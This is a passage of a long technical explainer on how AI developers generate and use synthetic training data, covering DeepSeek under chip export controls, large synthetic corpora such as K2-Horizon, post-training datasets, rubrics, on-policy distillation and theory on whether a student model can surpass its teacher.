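Anthropic did mention cost later. Its April 2023 policy summary of the work by Bai and colleagues describes the method as much less demanding of time and resources than collecting tens of thousands of human labels, and lists lower alignment costs as an incentive for other developers to adopt it. Anthropic's 2023 post *Claude’s Constitution* adds that human review requires "substantial time and resources" that many researchers lack, and exposes workers to disturbing text. Both documents promote a finished method, so they show that Anthropic valued the savings but not that it began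 the work for that reason.

The stronger evidence is that Anthropic kept using AI labels for harm after raising more than $7 billion by late 2023, ten times its total a year earlier. Lambert was by then describing its use of Constitutional AI as the largest confirmed use of synthetic data anywhere. If lack of money had been the reason for using AI labels, the company should have gone back to human ones. It may have kept the AI labels partly because they were still cheaper, but a rich company would have that reason too.

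### DeepSeek and the limits on chips

American export controls offer a rough natural experiment. Since October 2022 they have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which made computing power scarce for Chinese labs that had plenty of money, including DeepSeek. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that investors had last valued at $8 billion, paid for all of DeepSeek's work. "Money has never been the problem for us," DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

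Liang estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to getting less out of each token of data. Better data, including synthetic data, could in principle help with the second. He mentioned research on constructing data but went into no detail, and the advances for which DeepSeek became known in 2024 were on the first:

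- Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model keeps in memory about earlier text, to 5–13% of what the usual design needs.
- DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, which saves computation.

These changes let DeepSeek charge about one yuan per million tokens for its V2 model, roughly a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo.

DeepSeek also dealt with slower hardware without using synthetic data. It trained on the H800, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made to comply with the American rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by its engineers, explains that the connections between H800 chips in one machine carry 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900. The engineers put eight fast network cards in each machine to make up some of the difference. During training they avoided splitting a single layer's arithmetic across chips,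 because that needs constant traffic between them. They also scheduled the traffic so that chips kept computing while data moved.

DeepSeek did use synthetic data for other purposes. Its R1 model learned from its own attempts at problems, but generating those attempts takes computing power, so a shortage of chips is a reason to generate fewer of them.

A more recent account, about human labels, comes from minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors, which leaked online in July 2026. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* notes that neither Liang nor the company had confirmed them, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer a request for comment from Fortune (2026). In the excerpts that The Low Down translated, Liang says that high-quality labelling costs as much in China as in the United States and that DeepSeek can't afford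 to buy it on the American scale, so it labelled the cheaper data first and put half of its core researchers on the job. If the minutes are genuine, DeepSeek used its own staff because it was short of money for labels, and perhaps because models could not yet write the labels it needed.

Later in the same meeting, Liang said the bottleneck was time and that more money would not speed up the labelling. The two answers are hard to reconcile, and a founder talking to investors has reasons to emphasise both thrift and readiness to grow.

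The experiment has other flaws. The shortage was less strict than the rules suggest. ChinaTalk quotes an analyst's guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, though the company had publicly acknowledged only 10,000 older A100s. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang also told the investors that his company could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Labs also have little reason to publish their copying, so DeepSeek's papers probably overstate how much of its progress came from engineering. Other Chinese developers faced the same limits, and the Reuters review suggests that some responded by reusing answers from American models. The controls may therefore have encouraged some labs to use synthetic data and others to improve their engineering.

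### Records that would settle it

Project budgets would be more useful than company accounts. If the phi-1 team had asked Microsoft for money to pay textbook authors and been refused, lack of money would explain a case that now seems to be a counterexample. Dates from internal records would show whether large companies started using synthetic data earlier than their papers suggest, and OpenAI's post-training records from 2022 would be the most useful.

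OpenAI also knows which accounts generated large batches of questions and answers between 2020 and 2023, and how much each spent. If university accounts started long before well-funded start-ups with the same access, that would support the scarcity explanation. If both started within weeks of each new model's release, that would favour copying. Researchers could also compare groups that narrowly won funding for human labels in 2022 or 2023 with groups that narrowly missed it, to see whether the winners used less synthetic data.

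## How developers of all sizes use synthetic data

Since 2024, richer developers have made substantial use of synthetic data, and its use has grown along with budgets. This suggests that small laboratories did not adopt it only because they lacked money. The developers of phi-1 trained it on about a billion generated tokens in 2023. In November 2026, a university institute in Abu Dhabi released models trained on about 10 trillion, and described how it made them in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

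### From billions of generated tokens to trillions

NVIDIA made the 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens in Nemotron-CC by rewriting only the highest-quality web pages. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it used an open model from Alibaba to rewrite the next grade down, medium-high-quality pages, from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl. This added 2.1 trillion tokens. NVIDIA also translated foreign-language pages into English, and found after training had begun that its quality filter had given high scores to some translated advertisements and small talk.

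NVIDIA later used synthetic data to fill particular gaps. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it generated legal text. In one experiment, adding this text to the Nano model's pretraining raised accuracy on a proxy for LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, from 64.6 to 74.7. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it had a model translate English documents into twelve Indic languages, check the translations and rewrite those that failed. People reviewed only a sample, to improve the prompts and checks. These translations and natural Indic text together made up 10% of a 100-billion-token run. Larger shares helped more in NVIDIA's tests, with diminishing gains.

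Even well-funded companies can run short of good training text. Tramel notes that most leading models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Each part of the model is therefore trained on only a fraction of the text, and the model overfits more easily. In practitioners' experience, the performance of such models starts to decline after about two passes over the same text, compared with about four for ordinary models. Their developers need more distinct tokens, and rewriting existing text is one way to get them.

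Smaller companies can now commission synthetic text on this scale. Arcee, an American start-up, had DatologyAI prepare all the pretraining data for its Trinity Large model. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens: about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web pages, 1 trillion in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code. The largest training mixture contained 20 trillion tokens.

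| Project | Year | Synthetic pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 2023 | 1 billion |
| Cosmopedia | 2024 | 25 billion |
| phi-4 | 2024 | about 400 billion |
| Nemotron-CC | 2025 | 1.9 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | 2.1 trillion more |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | over 8 trillion |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | about 10 trillion |

The leading closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI has confirmed that it uses synthetic data but gives no amounts. Moonshot, by contrast, published its comparison of varied and repeated rewrites for Kimi K2. Tramel estimates that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on trillions of tokens of rewritten text, and he concludes that developers now build all frontier models this way. He works for a company that sells the hardware used for this, but nothing the laboratories have published contradicts him.

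### What went into K2-Horizon

The Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trained six K2-Horizon models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. They range in size from 0.9 billion parameters to 375 billion, of which the largest model uses 23 billion for each token. Four were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and the largest was trained on about 15 trillion. The institute released most of the pretraining data and the code that generated it, so its account is far easier to check than most.

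Its generated text falls into three main groups:

- **Mathematics.** The institute collected 250 million distinct problems and had two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, write out their reasoning and answers. This gave 1.2 trillion tokens. GPT-OSS then turned many of the solutions into study guides and dialogues, which added about 2 trillion.
- **Programming.** GPT-OSS invented 259 million tasks and solved many of them. Each prompt combined one of 1,304 standard algorithms, a snippet of real code and a random set of attributes, such as difficulty and field of application.
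- **Texts that show a way of thinking.** The institute started from questions that people had asked on Quora and Google, had a model write about 6 million deeper ones, and retrieved eight web documents for each. GPT-OSS used these documents to write pieces such as legal memos, lesson plans and project plans with a fixed budget. This gave 3.2 trillion tokens.

The random attributes keep the text varied, much as Pleias's constraint sampling does, and allow 66 billion combinations for the programming tasks. The institute checked this variety by compressing large batches of its text, since repetitive text compresses better. Its final "way of thinking" texts compressed about as well as natural text, while an earlier version without the attributes and the retrieved documents compressed too well. Some repetitive habits remained, such as GPT-OSS ending 73% of its programming tasks by wishing the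 reader good luck, which the institute had to strip out.

The mathematics problems were less varied, and programs had generated more than 80% of them from templates. Only 4% involved testing whether a large number was prime or finding its factors, but these accounted for 59% of the solutions in which Qwen3 exceeded its token limit.

The 10 trillion tokens are in categories that consist mostly of generated text and make up about 45% of the corpus. Model-written text probably makes up well over half of it, because the web category also includes NVIDIA's datasets. About three quarters of the tokens the institute took from those datasets are rewrites, translations or generated questions.

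### Leaving mistakes in

The institute did not check most of this text, either by comparing mathematical solutions with known answers or by running the generated code. It argues that in pretraining a model learns from each token separately. If a solution of 5,000 tokens contains the line 2 + 2 = 5, one token is wrong, and the model can still learn notation, method and how to set out an argument from the others. Discarding every solution with a wrong answer would lose all of that and make the data less varied. The institute did remove faults that spoil many tokens at once, such as unfinished answers and endless loops. It also checked one small set of instructions like "use exactly four paragraphs", because a simple program can do that.

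The argument works best if the mistakes are random. A generator that misapplies a theorem will repeat the error in thousands of solutions, and a student model will learn it as fact. The institute calls the mistakes ordinary noise in the labels, but it doesn't report how many solutions were wrong or whether the errors followed a pattern.

It put so much reasoning into pretraining because it expects a model that has already seen many kinds of reasoning to gain more from post-training. Tramel describes an experiment by Akter and colleagues that supports this. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, and for one model, worked reasoning made up 20% of the text. After pretraining, that model scored 49.9% on coding problems, compared with 40.9% for the baseline. The gap was wider after reinforcement learning, when the two models scored 32.4% and 13.2% on a different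 coding test.

### Choosing a mixture by prediction

Nobody can afford to train a 32-billion-parameter model several times to compare mixtures. The usual shortcut is to test them on small models and use the winner. The institute suspected that this would mislead it, because small models gain quickly from exercises and worked answers, while web text keeps paying off as models grow. It predicted the full-scale scores instead:

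1. For each of three candidate mixtures, it trained 33 small models, from 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 59 billion tokens.
2. It measured how well each model predicted several kinds of held-out text, such as code and web pages, and fitted a formula that gives this loss from the model's size and its number of training tokens. The formula is a relative of the one Hoffmann and colleagues used.
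3. It used the formulas to estimate the losses of models with 3.6, 7.0 and 31.2 billion parameters after 20 trillion tokens.
4. It fitted a second formula, on earlier experiments, that turns such losses into scores on 13 benchmarks, and applied it to the estimates.

The table compares the two mixtures that were furthest apart. The instruction-heavy one contains more examples of the kind developers use in post-training.

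| | Web-heavy | Instruction-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| Generated reasoning, behaviours and instruction data | 44.8% | 62.0% |
| Measured score at 1.5 billion parameters | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| Predicted score at 3.6 billion | 51.8 | 49.6 |
| Predicted score at 7.0 billion | 53.6 | 51.3 |
| Predicted score at 31.2 billion | 57.4 | 55.1 |

The institute followed the prediction and chose the web-heavy mixture. That may well have been the right choice, but it never trained a large model on the other mixture to compare. The estimates are for a model about 20 times the size of the largest in the fit and a training run about 340 times as long as the longest in the fit. The predicted lead stays at 2.2 or 2.3 points from 3.6 billion to 31.2 billion parameters, so model size seems to explain little of the reversal. Most of it must come from the much larger number of training tokens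 or from error in the extrapolation.

### How the models compare

The table gives results for the largest K2-Horizon model, three other open models and GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's low-priced model.

| Test | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total / used per token (billions) | 375 / 23 | 753 / 40 | 428 / 23 | 550 / 55 | not given |
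| Toolathlon-Verified, work with many software tools | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 67.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks at a command line | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 53.9 | 80.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, without tools | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 28.4 | 39.5 |
| CritPt, research-level physics | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 20.6 |

K2-Horizon does best at multi-step work with tools and worst at expert science. The smaller models follow a similar pattern. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 72.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen3.5 9B solved 50.8%. But the 32-billion-parameter version scored lower than Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B on seven of nine measures, often by a wide margin.

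These scores show that a developer can build a competitive model from a corpus that is at least 45% synthetic. They don't show how much the synthetic text contributed, because the institute trained no large model without it and most of its rivals use synthetic data too. The comparison for the largest model leaves out Moonshot's Kimi K3, which wrote some of the data for the last stage of training. The institute removed 88,625 documents that overlapped with its tests, and most of the overlap was with exam questions in MMLU and a harder version of it. Its method would miss test questions that a generator had paraphrased.

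### More and longer examples

Post-training datasets have grown because developers use many more examples and each example is much longer. Lambert's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* gives the sizes of the first three datasets below, and the averages are calculated from those sizes.

| Dataset | Year | Examples | Tokens | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2023 | 52,000 | about 10 million | 190 |
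| Tülu 3 | 2024 | about 1 million | about 500 million | 500 |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 2025 | 1.2 million | about 10 billion | 8,300 |
| K2-Horizon, mid- and post-training | 2026 | 106 million | 1.17 trillion | 11,000 |

Tülu 3 came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from a list of skills that open models lacked, such as mathematics, coding and following precise instructions. They gathered public data for each skill and generated more where it fell short. In training, the model first imitated example answers, then learned from comparisons between its own answers and other models', and finally did reinforcement learning on problems where a program could check the result.

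Their 70-billion-parameter model averaged 76.2 on their tests. Meta's assistant, built on the same pretrained Llama, averaged 74.1, so the difference comes from post-training. The 405-billion version's score on competition mathematics fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after training on the comparisons, then rose to 67.3 after training on the checked problems.

OpenThoughts was a collaboration among universities and small companies to build open data for models that reason at length before answering. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments. In most of them, they changed one step in making the data, generated 31,600 examples, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them and compared scores. Over four versions, the dataset grew from 17,000 to 1.2 million examples, and the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 14.3% to 69.0%.

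Some of their findings went against common practice:

- Up to 16 answers to the same question, sampled from the teacher, were a cheap way to enlarge a dataset and improved results.
- Questions written by a model worked about as well as human ones in mathematics. The best set of each kind led to scores of 58.8 and 58.5.
- QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on the same tests.
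- None of their methods for filtering out wrong answers improved the student model significantly.

The last result fits the institute's decision to leave mistakes in. However, Guha and colleagues got better results from the one or two best sources of questions than from a blend of 8 or 16, which seems to contradict the institute's emphasis on variety. The difference in scale may explain this. With 31,600 examples, every weak source displaces examples from a better one, whereas over trillions of tokens a single source soon becomes repetitive.

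### DeepSeek-R1 as everyone's teacher

The first three versions of OpenThoughts relied on DeepSeek-R1, as did much of the field. Voronoi's *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023* (2026) reports on 27 widely used open post-training datasets. American models, mostly OpenAI's, generated 82% of the rows in the 2023 datasets. In 2024, the rows came from both American and European models. In 2025, Chinese models generated 98%, with DeepSeek-R1 as the default teacher for reasoning.

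The exact percentages don't mean much, because a row can be a one-line instruction or a ten-page solution, some datasets don't name their teacher model, and one or two large releases dominate each year. The count is also hard to retrace, since the text names only one of the 27 datasets, NVIDIA's Nemotron. Without Nemotron, the Chinese share for 2025 falls to 88%. A more reliable figure is that 9 of the 11 datasets from 2025 had Chinese teacher models.

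Lambert explains that developers changed teacher models because the closed American services stopped returning the long reasoning that comes before each answer. A developer needs that reasoning to train a reasoning model by imitation, and open models provide it in full. DeepSeek's R1, released with open weights in January 2025, was therefore the obvious choice. By 2026 developers had more options, and K2-Horizon's developers used Alibaba's models, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at various stages.

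### Practice tasks for agents

A model that works as an agent takes many steps, such as opening files, running commands and reading the results. The web contains plenty of finished software but very few records of someone building it step by step, so developers generate these records.

K2-Horizon's developers started from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, usually with a discussion attached. GPT-OSS read each change and wrote a user request that the change would fulfill. Requests based on large changes usually included more hints, because the developers did not check the solutions and tasks that are too hard mostly produce wrong ones. A large Qwen model then attempted the tasks in a sandbox containing the project as it was before the change, producing 2.3 million recorded attempts.

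The tasks varied, but every sandbox kept the project in a folder called /workspace. The student model learned to look for that folder, and when a test put the project elsewhere without saying where, the model needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. The institute had to vary the folder names and retrain the model.

Reinforcement learning needs stricter tasks, because a faulty test would reward the wrong behaviour. The institute had an agent build a runnable copy of each project and write a test script. The institute kept a task only if the script failed on the old code and passed after the real change was applied. People had written that change, so the synthetic task still depended on a human solution.

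### Rubrics written by models

Many useful requests have no answer that a program can check. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly handled these with rubrics, which are lists of criteria specific to each request. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Under the rubric, the answer must give exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and the writing should be clear and engaging.

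A model usually writes the rubric. In one published prompt for science questions, the model gets the question and a reference answer and has to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria. Essential points can be worth up to 5, and common mistakes are worth −1 or −2. A second model then marks each answer against the list. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 1 and a penalty of 2 for a common mistake. An answer that meets the first two criteria but makes the mistake gets 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 points out of 9. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to give higher-scoring answers.

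Each prompt needs a new rubric, so some developers save work by starting from a general one for the subject. The model's biases also affect the reward twice, when it chooses the criteria and when it grades the answers.

### On-policy distillation

A student model trained to copy finished answers, as Alpaca was, gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes, and the damage can build up quickly. If it makes a serious mistake at one token in a thousand but always recovers at once, a 1,000-token answer contains one bad token on average. If it never recovers, so that every token after the first mistake is bad, the average is about 370. For 10,000 tokens, the averages are 10 and about 9,000. Lambert cites a similar theoretical result from robotics, in which the worst-case error grows with the square of the length when the learner copies, but only in proportion to the length when it practises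 on its own attempts. He treats this as an analogy for language models, since their training compares whole sets of probabilities instead of counting right and wrong moves.

On-policy distillation lets the student practise. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training. It works like this:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the same prompt and the student's answer. At each position, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
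3. Training compares the two sets of probabilities and moves the student's toward the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

With p(k) for the student's probability of token k and q(k) for the teacher's, the student minimises

Σ p(k) · log( p(k) / q(k) ), summed over every token k and every position in the answer.

Developers usually don't compute the whole sum. They take the token w that the student actually wrote and give it the score

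log q(w) − log p(w).

A student model has written "she poured the", for example. If it writes "tea" next, which it gave a probability of 25% and the teacher gives 50%, the score is log(0.50/0.25) = +0.69, and training makes "tea" more likely. If it writes "sugar", which it gave 20% and the teacher gives 2%, the score is log(0.02/0.20) = −2.30, and training makes "sugar" less likely. The teacher also scores the words after "sugar", so the student learns how to continue after a poor choice. This gives the student feedback on every token, while checking an answer gives one result for thousands of tokens.

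The formula weights the difference between the two models by the student's probabilities, whereas Hinton's uses the teacher's. Hinton's version penalizes the student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might produce, so the student is trained to cover everything. This version penalizes it for producing text that is unlikely under the teacher, so it can concentrate on a few of the teacher's most likely continuations. That suits a small model that can't imitate everything, though it probably makes the output less varied.

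The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher and student usually have to use the same tokens, so it is most common within one company's family of models. Xiaomi and DeepSeek use it to merge specialist models. Separate teams train specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, and a single student learns from whichever one suits the prompt. The smallest K2-Horizon model was also trained this way.

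The company behind the code editor Cursor used its Composer 2.5 model as its own teacher during training, so it didn't need a stronger one. A judge looked through the model's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint wherever it found a bug. The model reading its attempt with the hint then served as the teacher for the same model without the hint.

### Where people still supply the data

Companies still buy human preference data, which the leading laboratories treat as a competitive advantage. NVIDIA combines human comparisons bought from the labelling company Scale AI with judgements by models. Some researchers have had good results by sending the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Lambert notes that no study has worked out the best balance of human and model judgements across all subjects, partly because academics can rarely get good human data on a large scale.

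People also write the hardest problems, since a model can't reliably produce questions beyond its own ability or know the answers to them. The same is true of tests, though models now mark many of them. K2-Horizon's developers had GPT-5.5 judge some answers to Humanity's Last Exam, but people wrote the exam's questions and decided the correct answers. Lambert says human data sets the frontier and starts progress, which synthetic data then scales up.

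Unpaid human work is a larger input than any of this. Every K2-Horizon agent pipeline that starts from a pull request depends on programmers who explained their changes, and the trillions of tokens about planning and reasoning draw on an index of 994 million web documents.

### What a bigger budget buys

Rich and poor developers now generate data for many of the same reasons, but at very different scales. At the price per token Hugging Face paid to generate FinePhrase, the 10 billion tokens of OpenThoughts 3 would cost under $1,000 and the 10 trillion of K2-Horizon nearly $1 million. Both certainly cost more, because much larger models generated them. Guha and colleagues write that testing many data recipes is too expensive for most researchers, which is why many rely on rules of thumb.

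Large developers can also build their own teacher models. According to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, leading Chinese companies often build a model of 100 to 700 billion parameters and distil it into many small ones that customers can afford to run. Large developers use the rest of their synthetic data to rewrite web text, fill gaps in areas such as law or Indic languages, and build practice environments for agents.

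Small developers mostly reuse synthetic data that others have made and spend their own money on post-training, where a few thousand good examples can make a visible difference. *EngGPT2* (2026), for instance, used a training set of exercises and answers that Qwen and DeepSeek models had written and NVIDIA had released. The download was free, but NVIDIA's terms require anyone who distributes a model trained on the set to comply with the Qwen and DeepSeek licences too.

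## Can a model surpass the one that wrote its data?

Small developers mostly train on text that stronger models wrote, so they need to know whether a model trained this way can surpass its teacher. On the borrowed-capability view it can't, and the Berkeley student models, which learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, fit that view. *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning*, a survey for practitioners, applies the same limit to models that learn from their own output, saying this "limits the learning to the model's initial abilities". Researchers who think synthetic text is better training material can point to phi-1, which slightly outscored GPT-3.5 on a coding test after training on exercises that GPT-3.5 had written.

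### What rewriting cannot add

A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to favour the borrowed-capability view. It concerns mutual information, written I(X; D), which is the number of bits by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about X. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training. Let X be what a developer wants the model to learn about the world, D the training data and Z the trained model. If the model learns about X only through D, then

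I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

To prove it, split the information that D and Z together hold about X in two ways, which must agree:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The term I(X; Z | D) is the information about X that the model contains beyond what is in the data, and it is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; D).

By the same reasoning, a rewritten page can't hold more information about the world than the original page and the generator held together, because it depends only on those two and chance. If the bakery's web page doesn't list the price of a rye loaf, a rewrite can't reveal it unless the generator already contained that information. A model that trains only on its own unchecked output can keep or lose information about the world, but it can't gain any.

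Suppose a checker also judges the generated text, and call its verdicts S. The limit then becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D),

where the extra term is whatever the verdicts reveal that the data did not. A second generator or a supply of human text raises the limit in the same way, so the theorem doesn't stop a student from passing any one of its sources.

### Why real learners can still gain

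The inequality describes an ideal reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that reader with a particular set of models. They define the usable information in a text as the amount by which it lowers the loss of the best model in the set:

usable information = lowest loss without the text − lowest loss with the text.

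If the set contains every possible model, usable information equals ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds. If the set is limited, processing a text can increase its usable information. For a reader with unlimited computing power, an encrypted letter holds as much information as its plain text, but everyone else needs the plain text.

Suppose a page reports two coin tosses and a student has to predict whether they match. The page holds one bit of information about the answer, because the two tosses determine it. But a simple student that weighs each toss separately can only guess, because heads on either toss is equally common in matches and mismatches. If a generator adds "match" or "differ" to each page, the student gets every case right. The information this student can use has risen from zero to one bit, although the generator added nothing that couldn't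 be worked out from the page. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) likewise finds that the data processing inequality fails for a learner that updates its beliefs from limited data.

Checkers can help a model surpass its generator by adding information or computation. An answer key written by people may contain information that the generator lacks. A program that verifies proofs adds only computation, since every theorem follows from the axioms, but this can still help because no model can work out everything that follows.

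### Learning from one's own correct answers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, tested whether a model could improve by training on its own reasoning. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and questions with known answers:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples and have it reason its way to an answer for every training question.
2. Keep only the reasoning that ends in the right answer.
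3. For each question it got wrong, supply the answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. Remove the hint before training.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept, and repeat with the new model.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it reasoned from the worked examples. After STaR, it scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a version of GPT-3 thirty times its size that had trained directly on the answers. Part of the gain came from the answer key, since GPT-J reached 60.0% when it trained on the same answers without any reasoning. The other 12.5 points came from reasoning it had written itself.

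STaR needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2 couldn't get started even on addition, and GPT-J's score on school mathematics rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried a similar method, ReST-EM, on larger models at Google DeepMind. Their PaLM 2 models wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. A program compared the math answers with the known ones and ran the code against tests. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data, and trained the original model on them.

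Test accuracy in mathematics rose by 5.9 points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger one. The larger model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions. In programming, which had fewer training problems, a second round lowered the test score, probably because the model was overfitting.

Some of this gain came from the model doing reliably what it could already do occasionally. When the original model answered each mathematics question 64 times and took a majority vote, it scored 44.0%, more than the trained model scored with one attempt. But the trained model scored 48.8% with the same voting, so it had improved with or without voting.

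### How good the checker has to be

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions and 30% are correct. A checker that passes 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones keeps 285 of the 300 correct ones and 35 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 89% of the kept solutions are correct. The table varies the share of wrong solutions that the checker passes.

| Wrong solutions passed | Solutions kept | Right among those kept | Highest generator error rate the student can tolerate |
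|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 285 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 292 | 98% | 99% |
| 5% | 320 | 89% | 95% |
| 20% | 425 | 67% | 83% |
| 50% | 635 | 45% | 66% |
| 95% | 950 | 30% | 50% |

The last column comes from a theorem by Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*. If a checker passes a share r of right answers and a share w of wrong ones, the highest tolerable error rate is

1 / (1 + w/r).

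Below that rate, a student with unlimited data becomes perfectly accurate, and above it the student learns the wrong answers. The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, and the limit is the point at which wrong answers outnumber right ones in the kept data. The generator in this example is wrong 70% of the time, so the checkers in the last two rows fail. With real data, the shift from right to wrong answers is gradual.

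A checker that is good enough for easy problems can fail on hard ones. If only 5% of the solutions to a hard problem are right, a checker that passes all of those and 5% of the wrong ones keeps about as many wrong solutions as right ones.

STaR's checker verified answers perfectly but reasoning only weakly. With five options, nonsense reasoning followed by a random choice passes one time in five, as in the fourth row. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers with circular justifications. When they made the model's wording more random to collect more examples, bad reasoning reached the right answer more often and the model got worse. Singh and colleagues dropped hints from their method because, in early tests, hints led to many solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that STaR often harms calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

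Feng and colleagues tested their theory on a transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of a small matrix, numbers that ordinary software can compute exactly. After training on 200,000 solved examples, its answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it proposed 50 candidates, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the model couldn't pick out the good ones, and the candidate it ranked highest was that close only 19.2% of the time.

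New models trained on up to 10 million of a generator's unchecked answers did worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much data as the generator had learned from. Keeping only the answers within 1% of the truth nearly doubled accuracy. Even a poor checker helped, and by the paper's formula, the new models began to outperform the generator once the checker rejected a little under half of the wrong answers.

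The same researchers also trained Llama 2 on human summaries of an eighth of 307,000 news articles, then had it summarize all of them. Students trained on a random selection of its summaries at best nearly matched it. Those trained on the summaries closest to the human ones surpassed it, and training on the closest eighth gave better results than training on all the human summaries. That comparison favors the method, because the researchers selected summaries by word overlap with the human versions and scored the students the same way.

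Selecting summaries with Llama 3 worked no better than chance, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator. Llama 2 did better when it selected its own most probable summaries, but these were summaries of articles it had not trained on, so the student also gained new human text. The experiment is not evidence that a model can improve without an outside source.

Over many rounds of training, the checker limits how much a model can improve. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves, for simple models, that repeated training on checked output converges to the checker's knowledge, and that the gains last only if the checker is unbiased. A stricter checker changes how fast the model converges, but not where it ends up. In one test, an image model started with 500 handwritten digits and trained on its own filtered output for 40 rounds, after which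 its digits looked as sharp as those of a model trained on the full collection.

### Geometry without human proofs

Hard geometry proofs often depend on an auxiliary point, one that the problem never mentions. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side. Programs called symbolic engines can apply rules of deduction quickly and exactly, but they aren't designed to invent such points. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained a language model to supply them. Their system, AlphaGeometry, got its training data like this:

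1. A program draws a random figure, such as triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, and D as the midpoint of BC.
2. The symbolic engine deduces everything it can about the figure, including that the angles at B and C are equal.
3. For each fact, the program traces back the steps and the parts of the figure that the proof needed.
4. If the proof needed a point that the fact and its own figure don't involve, such as D, the program moves that point from the problem into the solution.

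The student is then trained on a problem about ABC whose solution begins by constructing D. The engine did not have to find D, because the random figure already contained it. Producing a problem together with its solution is much easier than solving a problem someone else has set.

The process started from nearly a billion random figures and produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, about 9% of them with auxiliary points. None of the theorems matched any of the 30 olympiad problems in the test. The engine that wrote the proofs solved 14 of these problems alone, 15 with points suggested by GPT-4, 18 with human-written rules for choosing points, and 25 with the trained language model. An average gold medallist would solve about 26.

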